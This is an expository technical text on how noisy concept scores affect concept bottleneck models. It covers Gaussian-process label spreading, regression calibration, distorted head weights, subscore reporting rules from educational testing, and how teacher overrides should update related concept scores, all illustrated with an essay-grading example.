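### Spreading a few expert labels

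When expert labels are scarce, VH-CBM ("vision-plus-human-guided concept bottleneck model") uses the similarity between images instead of the links between concepts. Debole and colleagues start with each image's embedding, the list of numbers that a pretrained network such as CLIP computes for it. They don't use CLIP's own concept scores, which they consider less reliable than the overall arrangement of its embeddings. They also tested DINO, a network trained on images alone.

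A separate Gaussian process for each concept then spreads the expert labels to other images. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Here the correlation between two images at distance d is

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where the model learns the length ℓ from data. Two images a distance ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at 3ℓ it is only 0.01. An expert's label for one bird therefore affects the estimates for similar birds and barely affects the rest.

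In its basic form, a Gaussian process computes its posterior mean with the same matrix formula as the score correction, Σ(Σ + D)⁻¹, but its Σ describes how similar the images are, not how related the concepts are. VH-CBM approximates this calculation and converts the results to probabilities, so the concepts themselves don't have to be Gaussian.

Debole and colleagues gave the model as many concept labels as 340 fully labelled images would have. The table shows concept F1, which here gives equal weight to a concept's presence and absence. Shapes3d contains images of computer-drawn objects, CelebA has celebrity faces, and Derma has skin lesions.

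| | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training images labelled | 0.71% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Best of three models without expert labels | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Standard model, same number of labels | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| VH-CBM with DINO | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Standard model, all labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

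A few hundred expert labels clearly help, but the table doesn't show how much the Gaussian process contributes, because VH-CBM also benefits from the pretrained embeddings. A fairer comparison is with a linear probe, which predicts each concept from a weighted sum of the same embedding. VH-CBM beat the probe in six of eight comparisons when it chose which concepts to have labelled, and in four of eight when they were chosen at random. The probe did about as well or better with DINO on CelebA and Derma.

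The Gaussian process's advantage is clearer in calibration. On a measure where 0 is perfect, VH-CBM with CLIP scored 0.02–0.04 on all four datasets. The linear probe matched it on Shapes3d but scored 0.07 on Derma, 0.23 on CUB and 0.28 on CelebA. VH-CBM's concept probabilities should therefore need little further shrinkage.

### When the linear rule is enough

For a single yes-or-no concept with trusted labels, a nonlinear correction can be just as simple as a linear one. The logarithm of the odds in the red-crown example is a straight line in the score:

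log odds = −7.75 + 11.1s.

Logistic regression of the labels on the scores estimates these two numbers directly, without separate estimates of the noise variance or a density. It gives the exact posterior if the noise is Gaussian with the same variance for every bird, and its output is always between 0 and 1. Adding the scores of other concepts as inputs extends it to related concepts, but only approximately.

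The linear rule is more sensible when the latent values are continuous and their distribution has a single peak, as may well be true of the average marks of many readers. It also works well when noise hides the shape of the prior. If the noise variance for red crowns were 1 instead of 0.09, the expected squared error would be 0.083 for the linear rule and 0.081 for the exact posterior. No score would then be strong evidence by itself, and a more complicated method would improve the estimates very little.

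The linear rule also requires few estimates, which helps when there are several related, graded concepts and only a few hundred labelled essays. Before choosing it, a model builder can plot trusted labels against scores. If the average label rises roughly in a straight line, a curve would add little. If it stays flat and then rises steeply, as with red crowns, there is good reason to use a curve.

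## What the correction changes in the final prediction

If the prediction head learns its weights from the noisy concept scores, it can usually learn the correction too, so a separate correction changes the prediction little. The correction matters more when the head learned from true concept values, when the noise changes, or when people read the head's weights as an explanation.

### What a trained head can learn by itself

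Suppose the head is linear, with weights W and a constant b. Applied to corrected scores, it gives

W(μ + A(s − μ)) + b = **WA**s + (Wμ − WAμ + b).

The right-hand side is also a linear head, but it uses the raw scores, with weights WA and a different constant. For example, the essay grader has weights of 40 for organisation and 60 for evidence. With the correction matrix A from the two-concept example, WA is about 55 and 24, and the constant is 12.6. The essay that scored 0.9 and 0.4 gets 71.7 whether we apply the original head to its corrected scores or the new head to its raw scores.

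A more flexible head, such as a neural network, gains no information from the correction either, because the correction is reversible. Multiplying A = Σ(Σ + D)⁻¹ by (Σ + D)Σ⁻¹ gives the identity matrix, so

A⁻¹ = (Σ + D)Σ⁻¹.

The correction is invertible unless one concept is an exact linear combination of the others. The corrected scores therefore determine the raw ones, and any rule that uses one set has an equivalent that uses the other. With unlimited data and an unrestricted head, the best possible accuracy is the same for both sets.

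With limited data, the correction can still help by changing which heads are easy to learn. Many training methods penalise large squared weights. In the earlier example with equal noise variances, the correction multiplied the average of the two scores by 0.78 and the gap between them by 0.29. A head needs larger weights to make the same predictions from the corrected scores, which raises the penalty for using the average by a factor of 1.6 and the penalty for using the gap by a factor of 12. The head will then rely less on the gap, which is sensible because the gap is mostly noise.

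Joint correction can also help a head that can't combine scores freely, such as a small decision tree that splits on one score at a time, because each corrected score already includes evidence from related concepts.

Statisticians have also debated whether prediction needs this correction. *MEBoost* (2017), a paper on choosing variables when measurements are noisy, recounts Buonaccorsi's argument that it doesn't, because future predictions will use noisy measurements too. The argument is right for simple linear regression with a large sample. But in the paper's simulations, correcting for the noise reduced prediction error even when the new inputs were noisy. The two results are compatible because the simulations involved selecting variables using finite samples.

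Zhao and colleagues train their correction matrix and linear head together on frozen scores, so a single linear head could make the same predictions. Any gain from the correction layer in their ablation therefore can't come from new information about the concepts.

### Heads that learned from true values

Under independent training, the head learns from concept labels, which we can treat as true values if they are accurate enough. Because the head is not trained on noisy scores, it hasn't adapted to them, and correcting those scores can improve its predictions considerably.

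Suppose the outcome y is linear in the true concept values:

y = b + Wz + e,

where e averages zero for any given z. Averaging over all essays with the same scores gives

E[y | s] = b + W E[z | s] + E[e | s].

If the last term is zero, the best prediction from the scores is b + W E[z | s]. The head should therefore keep its weights and take the posterior mean as input instead of the true values.

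This is regression calibration, the epidemiological method described earlier. According to *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026), Prentice introduced it in 1982 for studies of the time until an event occurs. Epidemiologists mostly use it to estimate W, but the algebra is the same. The matrix formula in *Addressing Confounding and Continuous Exposure Measurement Error Using Corrected Score Functions* (2024) also allows for variables measured without error. In the essay grader, word count could be one. Its noise variance is zero, so the correction leaves it unchanged but can use it to improve the other scores.

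If grades are exactly 40 times organisation plus 60 times evidence, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the predicted grade is

- 12.6 points with raw scores
- 10.0 points with each score corrected separately
- 8.9 points with joint correction.

A linear head trained on plenty of raw scores would also reach 8.9 points, by learning the weights of 55 and 24.

The condition that E[e | s] is zero means that the scores contain no information about the grade beyond what is in the true concept values. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) calls this non-differential error. The condition fails if, for instance, long essays get both higher organisation scores and higher grades than their true concept values justify, or if joint training lets information about the grade leak into the concept scores. The raw scores then help predict the grade in ways that the formula ignores, and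 a head trained on them may do better.

The outcome also has to be linear in the concepts. If it depended on the square of organisation, using the corrected score from the one-concept example would make every prediction too low by the posterior variance, 0.0133. For logistic regression, *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) explains that regression calibration is a good approximation when the noise is small or the noisy variable has little effect.

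### When the noise changes

A head trained on raw scores learns weights that suit one level of noise. If the noise changes, the head needs retraining on new graded essays. With a separate correction, the model builder only has to update D.

Suppose a better scorer reduces the noise variance of the evidence score from 0.04 to 0.01. The builder changes that number in D and recomputes A, which changes the combined weights on the raw scores from 55 and 24 to 39 and 48. The typical error falls from 8.9 points to 6.7. Keeping the old combined weights would give an error of 7.9 points, which is worse than the 7.2 from using the uncorrected scores with the true weights.

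The builder may not need labels to find the new noise variance. If the essays vary as they did before, the new noise variance is the new score variance minus the old prior variance, 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. If the students have changed as well, the builder can't separate the two changes using the scores alone. If only the students have changed, the builder needs to update μ and Σ instead of D.

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) makes a similar distinction for intensive care. A model may work for new groups of patients but fail in hospitals that measure patients differently, so validation should test both kinds of change.

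*Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019), a paper on choosing treatments from noisy patient data, proposes saving the correction's parameters from the original study and reusing them for new patients. It also considers the case where future measurements have no error. In the Gaussian model, this means setting D to zero, which turns the correction off.

All of this requires D to contain actual noise variances. If the correction and head were trained together on grades alone, many different values of D would give the same predictions, and replacing a learned value with a real noise variance could make the predictions worse.

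### Weights read as explanations

With enough training data, a linear head trained on raw scores learns WA instead of W. People often read a linear head's weights as how much each concept counts toward the grade, and noise can make this reading badly wrong even when the predictions are as good as possible. The table shows the result in the two-concept example.

| Weights on the true values (organisation, evidence) | Weights learned from raw scores |
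|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.11 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.43 and 0.33 |
| 40 and 60 | 55 and 24 |

In the first row, only organisation affects the grade, but evidence still gets some weight because it helps to estimate organisation. The problem is worse in the second row, where organisation has no effect on the grade but gets more weight than evidence because its score is less noisy. A student who read these weights might work on the wrong skill.

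*High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes the learned weights as biased toward zero, which is true with one noisy variable. With several related noisy variables, a weight can also grow, as organisation's does from 40 to 55. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) points out that noise in one variable also tends to bias the weights of related variables, and that this bias increases with the noise.

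If the noise variances are right, training the head on corrected scores recovers the true weights, but less precisely. The corrected scores for organisation and evidence have a correlation of 0.93, so it is hard to tell which of them the grade depends on. For the same number of essays, the standard error is about three times as large for the organisation weight and four times as large for the evidence weight.

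The weights are also very sensitive to mistakes in D. Suppose only organisation affects the grade. If the builder enters half the true noise variance for each concept, the head learns weights of 0.82 and 0.10, which is better than 0.73 and 0.11. But with noise variances of 0.03 and 0.02, which fit the scores equally well, it learns 7.8 and −3.6. The predictions are identical in every case, so the builder can't detect the error from their accuracy.

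A safer approach uses some essays that have both model scores and trusted concept values. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) uses such data to correct weights and calculate confidence intervals, without assuming that the model's predictions are accurate or that their errors follow a particular pattern.

### Concept noise in U-ACE and later work

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) introduced U-ACE, an early attempt to allow for concept noise in explanations. U-ACE explains an image classifier that has no concept bottleneck. It scores each image on a list of concepts, then finds the weighted sum of those scores that best reproduces the classifier's output.

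U-ACE uses CLIP, the picture-and-text network, to score the concepts, and checks how well the classifier's internal representation can reproduce CLIP's scores. A poor match means a large error for that concept. If ε is a concept's average error, U-ACE gives its weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance

λ / ε²,

where the method estimates λ from data. A noisy concept therefore needs strong evidence to get a large weight.

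This differs from the score correction, which puts the prior on the concept values. Regression calibration undoes the effect of noise on the weights, whereas U-ACE pulls the weights of noisy concepts further toward zero. In the earlier case where only evidence affects the grade, a penalty of this kind, with a strength equal to each concept's noise variance, would reduce the weight on evidence from 0.33 to 0.22 but the weight on organisation only from 0.43 to 0.41. U-ACE is therefore better suited to rejecting irrelevant concepts than to measuring the importance of a relevant but noisy one.

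The experiments support this use. Piratla and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguishes cars from planes, adding up to 50 irrelevant animal concepts to the list. U-ACE still ranked the relevant concepts highly, while two earlier methods got steadily worse as concepts were added. Another test used 40 categories from an image classifier, each with a known misleading cue, such as a door in pictures of doormats. U-ACE listed the cue among its top ten concepts for 25 categories, compared with 14 and 22 for the other methods.

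Piratla and colleagues also explained a scene classifier using two different image collections. Between the two, concept ranks, expressed as a share of the list, changed by 0.19 on average with U-ACE and by 0.32–0.41 with three earlier methods. But ranks based on human concept labels also changed by 0.41, so stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is right. They acknowledge that they did not measure precision on the misleading cues or test whether people find the explanations useful, and that U-ACE doesn't account for cases where CLIP itself hasn't learned a concept.

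Later work has studied noise in explanation methods that represent a concept as a direction inside the network, estimated from example images or texts. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the random variation in this direction falls roughly in proportion to the number of examples. *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that the importance scores computed from these directions may not stabilize at the same rate. The bias in the table of weights, however, remains no matter how much data the head has.

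Two other papers deal with uncertainty in the concepts themselves. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses five concept predictors by default, treats their disagreement as a measure of the model's lack of knowledge, and separately estimates how ambiguous the text is. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the uncertainty in concept labels written by language models and uses it in training.

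### A head based on prototypes

Changing the head is another way to limit the effect of noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* gives each class a prototype, a list with a one for each concept that should be present and a zero for each that should be absent. The head adds up the absolute differences between an image's concept scores and each prototype, then picks the class with the smallest total. For instance, a score of 0.7 for a concept that should be present adds 0.3 to the total.

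The paper compared the prototype head with logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, on images of birds, skin lesions and everyday objects. On uncorrupted scores, the prototype head was slightly less accurate (76.0% against 76.5% on birds, and 64.8% against 66.3% on skin lesions). When up to half of each image's concept scores were moved to a random value on the other side of 0.5, both heads got worse, but the prototype head was more accurate on all three collections, especially with moderate or heavy noise.

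The paper explains the prototype head's advantage by the amplification of errors in heavily weighted concepts, mentioned earlier. But the prototype head also computes a weighted sum. For a score c between 0 and 1, the difference from the prototype is 1 − c if the concept should be present and c if it should be absent. Choosing the class with the smallest total difference is therefore the same as choosing the class with the largest weighted sum, where expected concepts have a weight of +1, all others have a weight of −1, and each class has its own constant. The advantage comes from restricting the weights, which is a form of regularisation.

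The test also favored equal weights because it corrupted every concept equally often. In practice some concepts are noisier than others, and a head that gives more weight to the reliable ones could do better. The logistic regression weights were also fit before the corruption, so they couldn't account for it. The result shows that equal weights are a good precaution against unexpected noise, but not how they compare with a head that allows for known noise.

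### Thresholds and spread

A school might use the scores to find essays with excellent organisation, meaning a true value above 0.9. In the one-concept example, the true values have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so 6.7% of essays qualify. But 11.0% of raw scores and 3.3% of corrected scores exceed 0.9.

Minimising squared error doesn't give the corrected scores the right spread, because the variance of the true values has two parts:

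Var(z) = Var(E[z | s]) + E[Var(z | s)], or 0.0400 = 0.0267 + 0.0133.

The first part is the variance of the corrected scores. The second is the variation among essays with the same score, which the corrected scores leave out because the scores can't predict it.

The problem also affects final grades. If grades are 40 times organisation plus 60 times evidence, 5.7% of essays deserve more than 90, but joint correction predicts a grade that high for only 3.7%. A head trained on plenty of raw scores makes the same predictions, so its figure is also 3.7%.

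*Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2025) recounts that Arthur Eddington complained in 1940 that his correction formula was "not infrequently employed in an illegitimate way", because astronomers were treating the distribution of corrected values as the true distribution. Eddington explained that the distribution of corrected values is too narrow by about as much as the distribution of observed values is too wide. In the Gaussian model, the two errors are exactly equal when expressed as ratios. The standard deviation of the raw scores is 1.22 times that of the true values, which is 1.22 times that of the corrected scores.

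A simple remedy, which dates from work by Louis in 1984 and Ghosh in 1992, is to stretch the corrected scores until their variance matches that of the true values. With one concept, this replaces the factor ρ with its square root:

μ + √ρ (s − μ).

Stretching changes a score of 0.9 to 0.84, compared with 0.80 under the usual correction. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the squared error after stretching is at most twice the smallest possible, and that with one concept it is never worse than that of an unbiased estimate such as the raw score. Here it is only 10% above the smallest possible. With several concepts, their version also restores the covariances, so the correlation between organisation and evidence falls from 0.93 back to 0.8.

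The table compares the three kinds of score at a threshold of 0.9.

| | Raw | Stretched | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays above 0.9 | 11.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Share of these that are truly excellent | 43% | 54% | 69% |
| Share of excellent essays found | 70% | 54% | 34% |
| Essays on the wrong side of 0.9 | 8.3% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Expected squared error | 0.0200 | 0.0147 | 0.0133 |

Stretched scores give the right number of excellent essays but still misclassify many of them. If missing an excellent essay is as bad as selecting one that isn't excellent, corrected scores are the best choice. Ginestet, Best and Richardson (2011), in *Classification Loss Function for Parameter Ensembles in Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, prove that classifying by the posterior median makes the fewest such errors on average. For a Gaussian, the median equals the mean, which is the corrected score.

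When one kind of error is worse than the other, the best estimate is a percentile of the posterior other than the median. If missing an excellent essay is four times as bad as a false alarm, the school should select every essay with at least a 20% chance of being excellent. These are the essays with a corrected score above 0.80, which is equivalent to a raw score above 0.904, so comparing the raw scores with 0.9 happens to be almost ideal.

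If the school only wants to estimate the number of excellent essays, it can add up each essay's posterior probability of being above 0.9, without stretching anything. The average probability is 6.7%, as it should be.

Matching the variance isn't enough if the true values are far from Gaussian. Jaffe and colleagues give the example of a company that wanted to know how promotional e-mails affected different groups of customers. The usual corrected estimates were positive for almost every group, suggesting that the e-mails worked nearly everywhere. But the estimated distribution of true effects had two clusters, one centred on zero. Their method can separate the two clusters by matching the whole distribution, but recovering a full distribution from noisy data takes far more data than estimating a variance.

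In 1998, Shen and Louis introduced another method that also gives each case a suitable rank. It estimates the distribution of true values, then each case's rank, and then assigns the values in rank order, as *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) explains. This is useful when some scores are noisier than others, because sorting by raw score then doesn't give the best ranking.

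A head trained on true values should receive corrected scores as inputs, not stretched ones. Among essays with a stretched score of 0.84, the true values average 0.80, so the head's predictions for them would be too high.

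## Reading and overriding corrected scores

In the two-concept example, the correction raised the evidence score from 0.40 to 0.66 mainly because the essay scored 0.90 for organisation. An essay that scored 0.79 for evidence and 0.60 for organisation would also get a corrected evidence score of 0.66, although its strengths are quite different. A teacher who sees the corrected score will probably take it as a description of the essay's evidence alone.

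The corrected score is a good estimate of the mark that a large pool of readers would give, but it doesn't reliably show what the model detected in the text. This matters most when a student revises an essay. Raising the raw organisation score by 0.1 adds 0.043 to the corrected evidence score, while raising the raw evidence score by 0.1 adds 0.033. A student who only reorders paragraphs could therefore appear to have improved both organisation and evidence.

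### Subscores and Haberman's rule

This problem first arose in educational testing. A subscore is a score on one part of a test, such as the mathematics questions in a general exam. Students and schools want subscores because they seem to show strengths and weaknesses. But each subscore is noisy because it is based on only a few questions. The subscores on one test are also usually closely related.

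*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) proposes reporting a subscore only if it predicts its own true value with lower mean squared error than the total score does. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) expresses the same idea by saying that a useful subscore predicts a parallel version of itself on a future test better than the total score can.

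The rule compares each prediction's error with the error of giving everyone the average, which is the true variance τ². Shrinking the subscore by Kelley's formula leaves an error of τ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the subscore's reliability, so it removes a share ρ of the original error. Predicting from the total removes a share equal to the squared correlation between the total and the true subscore. The subscore passes if its reliability is larger than that squared correlation.

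*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) illustrates the rule with an exam for future primary-school teachers that has 30 questions in each of four subjects. An imaginary candidate gets 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but her total of 75 is close to the average of 78.6. Her mathematics subscore gives an estimated true mathematics score of 13.1, which suggests that she needs help with the subject. Her total gives an estimate of 18.3, which suggests that she is nearly average in it.

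The table shows the share of error that each method removes on this exam.

| | From the subscore | From the total | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics meets the criterion, so 13.1 is the better estimate for this candidate. For the other three subjects, a candidate's total predicts her ability in the subject better than her subject score does.

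Such failures are common. Sinharay and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 25 tests, 16 of which had no subscore that passed, though several of those 16 still reported subscores. In simulations, a subscore needed about 20 questions to pass, and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after Spearman's correction for noise.

In another experiment, they divided the teachers' exam into three short versions, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On the first version, 384 people did well in mathematics and poorly in science, but only 68% scored higher in mathematics than in science on either of the other versions. Of the 373 people with the opposite pattern, only about half scored higher in science again. Mathematics scores were higher on average, which partly explains why the first pattern recurred more often. Even so, a school that chose people for extra science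 lessons based on ten questions would often have picked the wrong ones.

The essay grader's evidence score also fails Haberman's rule. Its reliability is 0.50, while the sum of the two scores removes 0.67 of the error in estimating true evidence, and the organisation score alone removes 0.51. The organisation score passes easily, with a reliability of 0.80 against 0.67 for the sum.

Feinberg and Wainer offer a shortcut that needs only a subscore's reliability and its noise-corrected correlation with the rest of the test:

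1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation.

A result above 1 means the subscore adds value. The equation comes from simulations, and it agreed with Haberman's rule on all 12 subscores of two professional exams. Here it gives 1.02 for organisation and 0.87 for evidence, which also agrees with the rule.

### The case for borrowing

A failed subscore can be combined with the other scores, as in joint correction, instead of being dropped. Testing researchers call the result an augmented subscore, and *Augmented Scores* (Wainer, Vevea and colleagues, 2001) calls the method "borrowing strength". For the example candidate, a weighted average of her mathematics score and her total gives 14.4.

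The main argument for augmentation is accuracy. In the table, the combined estimate is more accurate than both alternatives in all four subjects, and it requires no extra questions. Sinharay and colleagues recommend that testing programmes consider it. They acknowledge that the public may not like a reading score that depends partly on writing. They suggest replying that the combined score better predicts how a person would do in reading on another test. They also compare it to car insurance premiums, which depend on education and marital status as well as driving experience.

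Two groups of researchers have argued that augmented subscores have validity problems, meaning that the scores may not support the uses people make of them. Sinharay, Haberman and Wainer disagree. Whether the scores are valid probably depends on the use. Borrowing from other subscores helps a licensing body that wants the best estimate of a candidate's mathematics skill, but it removes much of the contrast a student needs to see which skill is weaker.

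In the essay grader, joint correction removes 0.672 of the error in estimating true evidence, compared with 0.668 for the sum of the two scores. The corrected evidence score is therefore accurate mainly because it is effectively an overall score.

A more useful report for the student would describe the difference between the two concepts. Organisation is 0.50 above evidence in the raw scores and 0.13 above it in the corrected scores. The posterior standard deviation of this difference is 0.11, so there is an 89% chance that evidence is the weaker of the two. The teacher can tell the student to work on evidence, but shouldn't describe the gap as large.

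Another approach stops borrowing when a score is too far from its predicted value. The objective performance index, proposed in 1987, combines a person's subscore with the value predicted from the whole test, but leaves the subscore unchanged if the two differ significantly. This protects people with truly uneven abilities. In the essay example, though, the organisation score predicts an evidence score of 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.24. The observed 0.40 is only 1.6 standard deviations away, so a conventional 5% test would still allow borrowing.

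How reliable a score must be depends on who reads it. In *Subscores*, Haberman, Sinharay and colleagues require the highest reliability for decisions such as admission and licensing. Scores that guide study can be less reliable, but they must be reliable enough that extra lessons don't become "the futile pursuit of noise". Sinharay and colleagues add that there is little evidence that subscore feedback improves later performance.

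### Mixing that nobody intended

Concept scores can also mix information before any correction. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training makes each score predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. For example, small differences in the evidence score might also indicate the essay's length. Researchers call this leakage. It makes scores harder to interpret. It also makes overriding them risky, because replacing a score removes any extra information the head had learned to use.

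Almudévar and colleagues propose a training penalty that pulls each score toward a value determined only by the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are +3 and −3. If the penalty worked perfectly, the score would fully encode the label and contain no other information.

By that standard, joint correction introduces leakage deliberately. Among essays with equally good evidence, those whose true organisation is 0.2 higher get a corrected evidence score that is 0.086 higher on average. The matrix A shows exactly how much each concept contributes, and the raw scores can be recovered from the corrected ones, whereas a trained network provides no such record of what has leaked into its scores. Software can display both the raw and corrected scores, so that the teacher sees "0.40, corrected to 0.66" and can ask why.

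### Different groups, different corrections

In the insurance comparison, marital status has nothing to do with how well someone drove, whereas a student's organisation score at least comes from the student's own work. Giving each group of students its own prior mean, as in the earlier example of two schools, is like using marital status because it adjusts a student's score using information about other people. With a reliability of 2/3, identical essays scored 0.9 would be corrected to 0.80 in a group with a mean of 0.6, but to 0.77 in a group with a mean of 0.5.

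The argument in favour is that, if the difference between the groups is real, essays scored 0.9 in the second group really average 0.77. If the groups are equally large and the builder uses one prior with a mean of 0.55 for everyone, the corrected scores will on average be 0.016 too high in the weaker group and 0.016 too low in the stronger one.

But separate means reduce the expected squared error by only about 2%, from 0.0136 to 0.0133, and they cause students to be judged partly on the work of others, which they can't change.

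The difference between the groups may also come from the scorer. Suppose both groups write equally well, but the scorer marks one of them 0.1 too low. Using a separate mean for each group keeps all of this bias, while the common prior reduces it to 0.068. But the common prior would shrink a real difference of the same size just as much, and you can't tell from the scores alone whether the difference is real. Marks from readers who don't know who wrote each essay could help settle that.

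For individual grades, treating identical essays alike seems worth a 2% increase in error. The tradeoff may be different when a school authority wants to estimate each school's average, because the aim is then to measure the group itself.

### An override is a measurement without noise

Suppose a teacher reads the essay that scored 0.9 for organisation and 0.4 for evidence. She decides that 0.9 is the right score for organisation and enters it. If the software applies the usual correction matrix, it returns 0.80 for organisation and 0.66 for evidence, as before. Her judgement has no effect because the software corrects it as if it were another noisy score from the model.

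The measurement model suggests a better way. A value known to be right is a measurement with no noise, so the software should set organisation's noise variance in D to zero and recompute A = Σ(Σ + D)⁻¹. The organisation row of Σ is then the same as the organisation row of Σ + D. Multiplying that row by (Σ + D)⁻¹ gives a row of the identity matrix, so the entered value passes through unchanged. The new rows of A are:

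- organisation: 1 and 0
- evidence: 0.588 and 0.265.

Organisation stays at 0.9, and evidence becomes

0.6 + (0.588 × 0.3) − (0.265 × 0.2) = 0.72.

Evidence rises because the earlier correction had assumed that organisation was probably about 0.80. The teacher has shown that it is higher, and well organised essays tend to use evidence better. Starting from the corrected scores gives the same result. The posterior covariance of the two concepts is 0.0043 and the posterior variance of organisation is 0.0073, so evidence moves by 0.59 times the change in organisation:

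0.66 + 0.59 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.72.

With weights of 40 and 60, the grade rises from 71.7 to 79.4. If the software changed organisation but not evidence, the grade would be 75.8. The update also lowers the expected squared error of the evidence estimate from 0.0131 to 0.0106.

Overriding one score can change others, which can surprise the person who does it. If the teacher had set organisation to 0.6 instead, evidence would have fallen to 0.55. The software should therefore show her which other scores moved and let her enter values for those too.

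A single teacher's mark is also noisy, since the latent value here is the average mark from a large pool of readers. If her noise variance is 0.005 and her error is independent of the model's, her 0.9 and the model's 0.9 together act as one measurement with a noise variance of 0.0033. The corrected scores are then 0.86 for organisation and 0.70 for evidence. Many teachers would object to software that changed marks they had entered, even though shrinking those marks may be statistically sound. One solution is to keep the entered mark for the grade and use the noise variance only when updating the other concepts.

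This update is right when the person supplies information about the essay as it stands, but not when they ask about a hypothetical change, such as "What grade would this essay get if I improved its organisation?" Moving the paragraphs wouldn't improve the quotations, so the evidence score should not change.

### Overriding REC-CBM's scores

Zhao and colleagues simulated teachers overriding concept scores in REC-CBM. They replaced the model's scores with correct, deliberately wrong or random labels and recomputed the grade without retraining. They replaced up to four of the eight concepts on Mohler and up to all of them on the other collections. The table shows the highest grade accuracy reached with correct labels, and the accuracy after the most replacements with wrong or random labels.

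| | No override | Right labels | Wrong labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohler | 70% | 75% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| ASAP 2.0 | 64% | about 70% | about 30% | about 30% |
| MOCHA | 72% | about 75% | about 28% | about 28% |

Correct labels therefore raise accuracy by 3–6 points, and wrong or random labels lower it by roughly 30–45. The starting accuracy on MOCHA is well above the 60–64% in the main results, so the experiment may have used a different set-up for MOCHA.

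The contrast between right and wrong labels shows that the grade depends on the concept scores. Zhao and colleagues regard this contrast as the main sign that the model's explanations are faithful. But a head that receives only the concept scores has to depend on them, and wrong values would change its output even if the scores had misleading names.

The gain from right labels is small partly because the experiment first replaced the model's most confident scores, which are the most likely to be right already. The order can matter a great deal. In one of Park's tests on birds, five corrections raised a model's accuracy to 87.9% when they started with the most uncertain concepts, compared with 76.1% in random order.

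Zhao and colleagues give another reason. The correction layer shrinks every value it receives, including correct ones. They defend this as an intended trade of some "intervention head-room" for robustness to noisy scores.

The measurement model doesn't require this trade, because setting a known value's noise variance to zero leaves that value unchanged while noisy scores are still shrunk. Suppose a teacher using the current design confirms that the linked-list answer described earlier deserves the top level for fluency, which is 1.0 after rescaling. If the layer multiplies this value by about 0.51, as it did the model's own score, corrected fluency rises only from 0.485 to 0.51, and its contribution to the total for grade 4 rises from 0.35 to 0.37.

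Bypassing the layer would cause a different problem. The head learned its weights from scores of about half the original size, so a fluency value of 1.0 would contribute 0.72, about twice as much as before. A proper override needs noise variances that describe the actual noise and a head whose weights apply to true concept values, and REC-CBM's training doesn't guarantee either.

### Stochastic concept bottleneck models

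Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) had already built this kind of update into a model for images in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. If a user says that a bird's main colour is yellow, the model also raises its estimate of the probability that the crown is yellow.

The model's joint Gaussian over the concept logits has a mean μ(x) and a covariance Σ(x) for each image x. Σ(x) describes the uncertainty about the concepts that remains after the network has processed the image, so it corresponds to the posterior covariance in the essay example, not the prior covariance. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also tested a simpler version with one covariance matrix for all images, which was usually less accurate on photographs.

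When a user corrects a set of concepts C, the mean logits of the remaining concepts R become

μ_R + Σ_RC Σ_CC⁻¹ (η_C − μ_C),

where η_C are the logits assigned to the corrected concepts. With one concept in each set, this is the calculation that moved evidence from 0.66 to 0.72. The uncertainty about the remaining concepts also falls, as their covariance becomes Σ_RR − Σ_RC Σ_CC⁻¹ Σ_CR.

Choosing η_C is difficult because the user says only yes or no, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the logits in the training data for yes and the 5th for no. This can backfire in a model that links concepts. If the 95th percentile is 3 and the model had already predicted a logit of 4, confirming the concept would lower its logit by 1 and make related concepts less likely.

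Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose the logits that make the user's answers most probable, subject to two limits:

- Each logit must move in the direction of the user's answer.
- The new logits must stay inside a 99% confidence region around the predicted ones.

For a single concept, the second limit is 2.58 standard deviations from the predicted mean. A higher logit always makes a yes more probable, so the rule moves the logit to this limit.

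Such a large move can exaggerate the effect on other concepts. Suppose the model gives a yellow main colour a probability of 0.40 and a yellow crown 0.50, and the two logits each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. When the user says the main colour is yellow, the rule raises the probability of a yellow crown to 0.87. The exact calculation under the same Gaussian model gives only about 0.58, because it averages over all the logits that could have produced a yes, and many of them are quite low.

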